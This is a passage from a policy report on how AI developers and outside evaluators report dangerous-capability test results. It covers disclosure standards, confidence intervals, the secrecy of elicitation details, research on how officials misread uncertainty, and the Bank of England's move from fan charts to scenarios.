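OpenAI also keeps a dated record of changes to its report. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers comparing two models can use such a record to check whether both were tested on the same version of an evaluation.

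Outside evaluators have also begun to publish their own reports. SecureBio, which assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, published a separate report on the earlier GPT-5.5 and plans to publish more, partly to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

These changes mainly concern how developers present their overall verdicts. STREAM's criteria on intervals and elicitation apply to each benchmark separately. Measuring progress on those criteria would take another audit like the one from 2025, which Reed and colleagues recommended repeating for later models.

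### What laws and voluntary standards require

Laws in the European Union and California refer to developers' safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will assess and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how each law works.

In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. According to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter also requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Broadly, the result must not come from a fault in the test, it must hold under real conditions, and others must be able to obtain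 it again. That wording does not prescribe a confidence interval or a token budget, but a developer could hardly show that a result is reproducible without recording the scaffold, the budget and the other settings.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company that promised an interval with every result might face a fine for leaving one out, but a company that made no specific promise would be much harder to penalize, so developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

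In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step or would take it "as appropriate", and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but a company that matched the best-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

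Voluntary guidance is more specific. The international network published advice in 2026 for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds to that advice and covers evaluations more broadly. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a member of the forum, has described the standard and its own practices. The table compares these with STREAM.

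| Guidance | Uncertainty | Elicitation and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Results "should be reported with appropriate uncertainty quantification" | Record each change to the setup, the reason for it and its effect; "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled" |
| ISED | "Almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals" | Give the model version, settings and prompts, but withhold details that would help attackers |
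| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | No specific rule on intervals | Disclose scaffolds, tools, settings and model versions, and say if access was too limited |
| STREAM | An interval or similar measure, plus the number of runs for full credit | List the methods, plus the token or time limits for full credit |

The network's guidance doesn't cover AI agents, uplift trials, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, though the network says that much of its advice also applies to agents. The guidance therefore fits a multiple-choice virology test better than a simulated attack on a company's computer systems. It does cover some details that are easy to overlook, such as the need to record which company hosted the model. Two companies can host the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change its capabilities.

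ISED also calls on evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer, because an interval can't account for a conflict of interest. AEF-1 emphasizes independence more. As SecureBio describes it, funding must not depend on the results, and the evaluator controls the analysis and the report. Developers can see the report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance". If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Such a statement would help readers of a heavily redacted report, such as METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, but they still couldn't check the missing evidence.

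### Keeping details from attackers

ISED points out that publishing everything about a test of safeguards could give attackers step-by-step instructions. The case for secrecy is strongest when the methods testers used to get dangerous answers still work against a model people can use.

Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests, based on discussions among its member companies:

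| Who gets the information | What they get |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and most elicitation details |
| Only those who need it to act, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, private test sets and training data |

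The developer can share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Elicitation was the most disputed item. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public category. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours that testers spent and general principles, such as whether the model could use tools. These figures and principles would show roughly how hard the testers tried, but not whether they made a basic mistake.

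STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details from the public if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute. That party then provides a statement for the report about the withheld information. For elicitation, it can check the methods and publicly confirm that they followed good practice. For instance, it could confirm that the fine-tuning data suited the test without revealing the data.

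An outside statement is weaker than publication because readers have to trust one organization's judgment. It also depends on access, and the UK institute might not receive the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. The statement is most useful when it describes what the outsider checked, because "We reviewed the elicitation methods" could mean that someone read a two-page summary or that a team spent two weeks rerunning the tests.

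The danger of publishing details also depends on the result. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. The public needs the details most in that case because the claim depends on elicitation, and publishing them seems less dangerous because the developer has already concluded that the model can't do the dangerous task. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer has more reason to keep the methods private and publish only the level of risk. The argument for openness is weaker if the claim of inability is wrong, since the published methods might then give attackers a useful starting point.

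Secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing example questions in the 2025 reports. The Forum's public category includes one example from each benchmark, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed, and OpenAI had published redacted examples in its 2024 trial with GPT-4. Publishing a single question also poses little risk of it ending up in the training data of later models, which is another concern developers have.

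### Missing settings across public benchmarks

Reporting gaps extend well beyond dangerous capability tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines public records about models, benchmarks and test runs. For each result, it shows who reported the score, whether the basic settings are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, and whether other sources disagree. The tool fills in its cards from existing records because, the paper says, developers have been slow to adopt forms they must complete by hand.

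The collection has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues grouped them into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum number of tokens from 95.6%. For most tests, these are the only two settings the tool checks for. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the tool checks for.

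Developers' own results had the largest gaps. The collection had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The tool could miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a long report, which may partly explain the figure of exactly zero.

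Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organizations in 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the tool uses the same cutoff for large and small tests. If a model has a 50% success rate on 100 questions, with a within-task correlation of 0.6, two identical tests would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time. Without the settings and the number of runs, readers can't tell a chance difference from one caused by a larger token budget.

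The records were least complete for agents, which matter most for cyber tests. The tool has separate fields for an agent's evaluation plan and the limits on its run, and both were empty in every case.

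## How officials and other readers interpret estimates

A model report can meet every reporting standard and still fail if the official who reads it remembers only the number in the middle of the interval. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tested how officials handle uncertain estimates, mostly in foreign aid and national security. The experiments were about school enrollment and hostage rescues rather than AI models, but in many of them officials had to form a judgment from someone else's estimate, much as readers of a model report do.

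### Whether officials notice how wide an interval is

A reader who already has a view should move further toward a precise new result than toward a vague one. Bayes' rule gives the right distance. If the reader expected an effect of $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and a study finds $Y$, the new expectation should be

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + k\,(Y - \mu_{\text{old}}), \qquad k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}^2}{v_{\text{old}}^2 + v_{\text{study}}^2}$$

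Here $v_{\text{old}}^2$ is the variance of the reader's earlier belief and $v_{\text{study}}^2$ is the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrollment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new study estimates a 5-point increase. If the study's 95% interval is plus or minus 2 points, $k$ is 0.49 and the official should expect an increase of about 3.5 points. If the interval is plus or minus 5 points, $k$ is 0.13 and the official should expect 2.4. Variance neglect means giving too little weight to this difference in precision.

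*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports an experiment on how people revise their estimates after seeing study results. Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people, mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others worked for aid agencies and development banks or were researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school program, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and then assigned probabilities again. The experimenters randomly varied the width of the intervals around the results and whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected.

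Participants gave imprecise studies too much weight relative to precise ones, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. There was clearer evidence, from a second measure, that they moved too far toward new results in general. In a simulation based on that measure, a typical participant who had read six studies would have a 95% credible interval 2.2 points wide, when the evidence justified 3.2. This overconfidence is large, but it differs from ignoring the width of an interval, because the measure subtracts a fixed amount from every study's variance, which by itself would make a reader respond more to differences in precision.

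Participants seem to give the width of an interval some weight, though too little. In another part of the experiment, 308 of them divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one person's choice. On average they gave 36% to cash transfers. Those who saw wide intervals around the cash transfer results gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers than those who saw narrow ones, and 5.7 points more to research.

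The policymakers began with the highest and firmest expectations, although they said they knew less about the programs than the researchers did. All three groups showed similar biases, including a tendency to revise their expectations more after good news than after bad news. The effect of this bias on AI testing is harder to predict, because a high score on a hacking test is bad news for an official who worries about attacks but may be good news for one who wants a capable national industry.

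The data are noisy. Only 55% of the responses implied a $k$ between 0 and 1, which means many participants either moved away from the new evidence or overshot it. The sample also included so few policymakers that the experiment could have missed real differences between them and the researchers.

### Sample sizes in place of intervals

Vivalt and Coville then asked 877 online workers how many tokens they would pay to see studies of different precision before guessing a program's effect. The workers responded little to intervals when deciding how much to pay, and did somewhat better with sample sizes.

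| Description of the study's precision | Average offer for the most precise study | Average offer for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| What a Bayesian with the same beliefs would pay | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

Each column describes studies of equal precision, so the offers within it should have been the same. But the workers paid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% one, apparently because 99% sounded better. These workers were also unusually careful, having passed attention checks that about 90% of those who tried the task failed.

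A model report could therefore give the sample size next to the interval, but that number has to reflect how much information the runs gave. In the earlier invented example, 250 runs on 50 tasks gave about as much information as 74 independent runs, so a reader who saw "250 runs" would trust the score too much.

### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Many judgments about dangerous capabilities express uncertainty with a phrase instead of an interval. Anthropic, for example, held a judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Governments have long had trouble with such phrases. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had a "fair" chance of success. General Gray, who worked on the assessment, had meant about three chances in ten, but President Kennedy's advisers took the word as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability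 Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) cites a history in which Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on numbers.

Readers can misunderstand probability terms even when a report defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave ordinary readers sentences from IPCC reports, many took the phrase to mean a probability much closer to 50%. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations nearer to the intended meaning. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) presents new lists of terms based on evidence about how people understand them. Readers understood these lists better than those used by the IPCC and by US and British intelligence bodies.

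Intelligence agencies have often resisted putting numbers on their estimates, partly for fear that a figure such as 65% would look more scientific than it is and encourage officials to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, at two military education programs. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages. Half saw the chances in words and half saw them as percentages, with 65% in place of "likely" and 80% in place of "very likely". They then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for acting and for waiting.

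Giving officials numbers instead of words did not make them more willing to take risks. Among 199 officials at one program, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Support for waiting for more information was higher with numbers, at 4.11 compared with 3.14. But among 208 officials at the other program, who read about three operations, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance.

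The difference between the two groups may come from the scenario. The first group read only a version of the hostage raid with middling odds. In the second group, that version also produced a large drop of 0.92 points, and it was the only one of nine versions with a significant effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them cautious in general. Friedman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officials were weighing the risks more carefully or disliked basing a decision on numbers.

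A numerical estimate can leave out how well supported it is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence with which analysts reach it. An evaluator might put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 40% after one weak test, or at 40% after months of work. Further testing is more likely to change the first estimate, so an official would have more reason to wait for further testing in that case. A phrase such as "some uncertainty" could refer to the probability, the confidence or both.

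### How certain officials are of their own judgments

Officials are also overconfident in their own estimates. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

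Friedman scored these answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than if they had always answered 50%. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence outweighed its benefit to their scores.

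Before taking the survey, some randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a large gain for so little effort, but even these officials did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

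Officials also tended to agree with whichever statement they saw. Friedman gave some of them a claim and others its opposite. The average probabilities for the two should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. Asking an official only "Has this model crossed the threshold?" may therefore produce a higher estimate of danger than asking "Is this model still below the threshold?" An agency can guard against this by asking some staff the first question and other staff the second.

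The survey measured quick reactions, and its results depend partly on how hard the questions were. Officials who work more slowly may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. The evidence comparing words with numbers is also mixed. In the 2017 experiments, officials who estimated probabilities in numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, mostly because of the weakest performers. In the much larger 2025 study, the choice between words and numbers made no meaningful difference.

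### How readers outside government use a range

Experiments on the public have found misreadings that researchers have not yet tested for in officials. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli gave people temperature forecasts with an 80% interval, a range that should contain the actual temperature four times out of five. Some readers mistook the top of the range for the day's high and the bottom for the night's low, treating the range for one uncertain temperature as two definite forecasts.

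Some readers see that a number is uncertain but take little notice of how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which readers saw a British unemployment figure with its real range, a range half as wide or one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. This resembles variance neglect, but the readers had nothing to compare the range with, and few people know whether 142,000 is a wide range for an unemployment figure. Readers of a capability score have the same difficulty unless the report explains what difference in the score would matter.

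Readers can also mistake what an interval describes. A confidence interval for an average shows how precisely researchers know the average, so it narrows as they test more people. A prediction interval shows where individual results are likely to fall, so it stays wide however many people they test. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw prediction intervals. They also underestimated how much individual outcomes varied. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports the same confusion among experts.

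A reader who sees only the confidence interval from an uplift trial could easily think the AI model helped nearly everyone. Suppose 400 people with a model score 5 points higher on average at planning an experiment than 400 people without one, and the standard deviation in each group is 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.2 to 7.8 points, which is strong evidence that the model raises the average score. But if scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with the model would outscore a randomly chosen person without it only 57% of the time.

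The average can also mislead in the other direction. In the same invented trial, the share of people who score at least 40 points above the unaided average would rise from 2.3% to 4.0%. If only people that skilled could carry out an attack, the number of potential attackers would grow by about three quarters. An official needs to see the spread of individual results to notice this.

### The Grand Forks flood

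The flood of 1997 in Grand Forks, North Dakota, shows what can happen when people plan around a single number. That February, after heavy snow, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet with average precipitation. The city raised its dikes to roughly 52 feet. A blizzard struck in early April, and the Weather Service raised its forecast only in the last days before the crest. The river reached 54.35 feet and flooded much of the city, and most of its roughly 50,000 residents had to leave.

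Many residents and local officials blamed the forecasters. The Weather Service's defenders replied that people had expected too much precision from an outlook issued weeks in advance. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who studied the case, found that people had interpreted the same two figures differently. Some took 49 feet as the maximum, some expected a crest very close to 49, and others thought the river would crest between the two figures. Pielke held both sides responsible, because the forecasters had not made clear how far such forecasts usually miss, and the local decision makers had not allowed for that error.

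The forecast was about 10% too low. A range around 49 feet would have warned people about errors of this size. But the forecast was also conditional on average precipitation, and the blizzard broke that assumption. A city that had kept the condition in mind would have had reason to build higher as soon as the blizzard hit, without waiting for a new forecast. Someone who plans around a capability score measured with a small token budget makes the same mistake of overlooking a condition if attackers can use a larger budget.

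### Why analysts leave uncertainty out

The economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysis often has "incredible certitude", meaning exact conclusions that rest on weak assumptions. One of his examples is a March 2010 estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on what bills will cost. The office estimated that the health care legislation then before Congress would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although nobody could have known the effect of such a complicated law that precisely.

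Manski blames the incentives analysts face. Journals and colleagues reward strong, novel findings, and the public and politicians reward simple answers. An analyst can get a more exact conclusion by assuming more, but each extra assumption makes the conclusion less believable. He recommends that analysts start with assumptions most people accept, report the range of answers these allow, and then show how stronger assumptions narrow that range.

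People often make decisions with a range in front of them, though the usual objection to reporting one is that officials need a single number to act on. A budget office does have to enter a figure in its tables, and a developer has to decide whether to release a model. But Vivalt and Coville's participants moved money toward research when they saw wide intervals, a sensible response that a point estimate alone would not have prompted.

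Developers have similar incentives when they report whether a model crosses a threshold. A finding of "below the threshold" allows a release to go ahead, while a range that includes the threshold invites demands for more tests or stronger safeguards. Following Manski's approach, developers would report the result under several assumptions about elicitation, starting with the least favorable ones that experts consider realistic.

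### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Analysts also worry that people will stop believing them if they admit doubt. This fear was one reason the Weather Service gave no margin of error at Grand Forks, according to the statistician Nate Silver. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read about topics such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, while others saw the figure with either a numerical range or a sentence saying it could be higher or lower.

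The next table combines the first four experiments. The effects are in standard deviations, compared with readers who saw only the figure.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range slightly lowered trust in the figure, which is reasonable given its uncertainty, but barely changed trust in the source. A vague statement lowered both kinds of trust more. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" usually had no effect, because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

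Later studies mostly found the same. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 hospitalization rates and 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A second study, in the United Kingdom, found no significant loss of trust when a forecast was given with a range. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven of the 28 had no major design flaws, but those seven also showed no overall effect.

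An average effect near zero can hide strong individual reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs are one possible reason for the difference. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence supports what the reader already believes. Someone convinced that AI models are harmless may therefore be annoyed by caveats on a reassuring test result.

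The effect of reporting uncertainty on credibility also depends on the type of uncertainty. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it, by 0.12. METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold, which described how METR's and Anthropic's staff leaned, may therefore have reduced trust more than an interval would have. The effect is too small to justify hiding a real disagreement.

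Stating uncertainty can also protect trust in a source that later turns out to be wrong. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, had 800 people read an invented statement in which a health authority reported no link between a new vaccine and heart inflammation. When the finding later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had been open about the uncertainty at the start. This is a strong practical reason to state uncertainty in AI testing, where results go out of date quickly. METR lowered some of its time horizon estimates by up to 20% after correcting an error, and the intervals it had published from the start gave readers some warning that the estimates could change.

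### What probably carries over to AI evaluations

None of these experiments gave officials an AI evaluation to read, so any application to AI testing is an inference from other fields.

Readers of dangerous capability evaluations probably also make too little use of the width of an interval. Policymakers, researchers and online workers have all shown this tendency, and officials usually know less about AI benchmarks than about school programs, so it is harder for them to judge whether an interval is wide. Vague words are likely to cause as much trouble in these evaluations as in climate reports and military planning. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" may cause more, because readers have to guess both the size of the effect and its probability.

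It is less clear that numbers would make officials more cautious about AI. In the hostage experiment, caution meant not approving the raid. With a new model, not acting could mean withholding permission to release it or not demanding stronger safeguards, and these have opposite effects on safety. How an agency frames the decision could determine which one officials choose.

The findings on trust may not carry over well to capability evaluations either. Most participants were members of the public who read one statistic from a neutral or official source. A developer reporting on its own model benefits from a favorable verdict, so readers may suspect that it is using uncertainty as an excuse. Most of these studies also used a range to express uncertainty about the number itself, whereas much of the uncertainty in a capability test concerns the quality of the evidence, such as whether the testers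 elicited everything the model could do. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that researchers know little about how people respond to statements about the quality of evidence.

These experiments varied intervals, words and percentages, but the largest gap is that none tested whether readers remember that a result holds only for a certain scaffold, budget or set of safeguards. Grand Forks suggests that people forget, but it is one case. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show officials the same hacking score with and without the token budget stated, then ask what an attacker with ten times the money could do. Vivalt and Coville's participants typically needed about half an hour for a harder exercise, and military colleges have already got nearly all their students to take part in a survey.

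## Fan charts and scenarios as ways to show uncertainty

A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands of probability around a central path. A scenario describes a set of conditions and the result that would follow if they held. The Bank of England drew fan charts for almost thirty years before moving toward scenarios. Its forecasts, like capability scores, can be wrong either by chance or because the conditions they assume don't hold.

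### How the Bank built a fan

From 1993 the Bank published a line for expected inflation with a blue band around it. The band extended on each side by the average past forecast error, so inflation would normally land inside it just over half the time. In *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained why the Bank gave up this chart. Readers concentrated on the line, made too much of small changes in it, and often mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower limits. The Bank replaced the chart with its first fan chart in February 1996.

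To draw a fan, the Bank needed a central path, a width and a skew. The central path was the most likely inflation rate, or mode, at each date. The width came from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the committee that sets interest rates could adjust it.

The skew showed whether the risks were greater on one side. If the committee worried about a particular risk, staff ran an economic model under an alternative assumption, and the committee gave that alternative a probability. For example, an alternative that would add 2 percentage points to inflation and has a 20% chance raises the mean forecast by 0.4 points. The Bank set the gap between the mean and the mode equal to the sum of these effects.

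The fan chart therefore included scenarios from the beginning, but readers saw only their combined effect. A scenario with a 10% chance of adding 4 points also contributes 0.4 points, although a household might prepare for it quite differently.

To get a lopsided distribution, the Bank joined two halves of different bell curves at the mode, $m$. With a spread of $\sigma_1$ below the mode and $\sigma_2$ above it, the probability density is

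$$f(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}\times\begin{cases} e^{-(x-m)^2/2\sigma_1^2} & x \le m\\[4pt] e^{-(x-m)^2/2\sigma_2^2} & x > m\end{cases}$$

Both halves of the distribution have the same height at the mode, so the area of each is proportional to its spread. If the spread is $\sigma_1$ below the central line and $\sigma_2$ above it, the probability above the line is $\sigma_2/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$. With spreads of 1 below and 2 above, this probability is two thirds.

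Suppose the central line is at 3% inflation with those spreads. The median is then about 3.6% and the mean about 3.8%. The Bank drew the darkest band by moving outward from the mode, keeping the probability density equal at the band's two edges, until it had covered 10% of the probability. Here that band runs from 2.9% to 3.3%, so the median and the mean both lie above it. The Bank then added lighter bands in pairs until it had covered 90%, which here extends the fan from 1.4% to 6.3%.

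Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that a central path based on the mode understates average inflation when the risks are on the upside. He proposed bands with equal probability on either side. In the example, his darkest band would run from 3.4% to 3.8%. A reader who looked only at that band would expect noticeably higher inflation than one who looked only at the darkest band of the Bank's chart, even though both charts would come from the same distribution.

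The bands also depend on assumptions that the colors don't show, including that future errors will resemble past ones, apart from the committee's adjustments, and that the distribution has one peak. Each band applies to one date at a time, so the chance that inflation stays inside the 90% band for the whole forecast is below 90%. The early fans also assumed constant interest rates, and their width included no uncertainty about rates.

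### Why Bernanke recommended dropping fan charts

By 2022 the Bank was using the skew to send a message. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Ramsden, who that November called a historically large skew "our way of quantifying that upside risk on inflation". The next year, after inflation far exceeded its forecasts, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods.

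In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) called past forecast errors a defensible starting point for the width of a fan chart. He was much more critical of the Monetary Policy Committee's changes to the width and skew. From his interviews and three weeks at the Bank, he concluded that these changes had little or no explicit basis in data, so the finished chart gave a false sense of precision. The committee also adjusted the fans for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically making them consistent with one another. Doing so would have taken hundreds of simulations, which he thought impractical.

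He might have kept the fan charts if they had helped people understand how uncertain forecasts are. But most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts conveyed little, and news reports rarely showed them. He recommended replacing them with a section on the Bank's past errors and the main risks, and publishing selected scenarios alongside the central forecast.

A separate criticism in the review is more relevant to capability tests. By convention, the Bank's forecasts assumed that interest rates would follow market prices and that the government would do only what it had announced. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would not help households with their energy bills, although people generally expected it to. Even a perfectly calculated fan around that forecast would have been centred on an outcome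 that few people expected.

Later evidence suggests that assumptions of this kind caused much of the Bank's worst error. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the rate-setting committee, cites the Bank's evaluation of its August 2021 forecast. According to that evaluation, changes in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, along with other global factors, explained much of the inflation error at its peak in late 2022.

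In its reply to the review, the Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public, but left open whether scenarios could fully replace them.

### Three scenarios and no central forecast

By November 2025 the Bank of England was publishing scenarios in its quarterly *Monetary Policy Report*. The February 2026 edition called the central projection "a reasonable baseline" for most of the committee if two named risks did not materialize. It then used scenarios to describe other ways the economy might develop. This was close to what Bernanke had proposed.

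The Bank of England went further in April, after war in Iran had made energy prices very hard to predict. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) that month contained three scenarios and, as Taylor notes, no central forecast. In Scenario A, according to Reuters (2026), energy prices followed the futures markets and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. In Scenario B, energy prices stayed high for longer. In Scenario C, energy prices rose severely, to roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied, and had a stronger effect on wages and other prices.

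Rate-setters soon began to explain their plans in these terms. investingLive (2026) reported in May that one member, Dhingra, thought interest rates were already high enough for Scenario B. Another, Breeden, said the Bank would have to act quickly, and possibly forcefully, if the conflict dragged on and pushed up wages and other prices. A fan chart would have made this harder to explain, because it does not separate the reasons inflation might be high.

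Taylor said the reaction to dropping the central forecast was mostly positive, but he objected that scenarios can't provide a probability distribution. He added that households and investors still want to know what is most likely, and will hear it from someone else if the Bank doesn't tell them. The economist Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, had also pointed out that people tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as the forecast.

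In his speech, Taylor calculated the path that the Bank's usual assumptions would have given in April. It lay between A and B, so anyone who mistook B for the forecast would have expected more inflation than the Bank's traditional method implied.

The three scenarios also varied both the size of the energy shock and the response of wages and prices, so readers couldn't tell how much of the difference between A and C came from each. Taylor charted all nine combinations, but the chart was crowded and, as he acknowledged, hard to read.

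Other critics focused on how the new approach might affect confidence. *The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collects responses from people who follow the Bank. One of them, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price, warned that guiding interest rates through scenarios might raise the extra return investors demand for risk. Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions* reports a complaint that the April scenarios came without an explanation of their differences from the oil shock estimates the Bank had made eight months earlier.

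Scenarios are also harder to check afterward than fan charts. Over many forecasts, inflation should fall inside a 90% band about nine times in ten, so outsiders can tell if the Bank has drawn its bands too narrow. A scenario can be checked only if its conditions come about, and most never do.

Taylor defends the fan chart by arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not the Bank draws it. He blames the chart's poor reputation on mistakes in the central forecast and the skew, and on the mixing of past statistics with judgment. He also recommends giving readers some guidance on the probability of each scenario. This would restore scenario probabilities, which the early fan charts used but did not display.

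### How people read the bands

A central bank may lose some influence over expectations when it adds an uncertainty band to its projection. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) had groups of seven people forecast inflation in a simulated economy for two sequences of 30 rounds, and paid them for accuracy. Each group's median forecasts helped determine actual inflation. Some groups saw no projection from the simulated central bank, some saw a projection drawn as a line, and some saw the line with a band that would contain inflation about 66% of the time.

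| Result in the group sessions | No projection | Line only | Line with band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-period forecasts within 0.05 points of the central bank's method | 15% | 41% | 34% |
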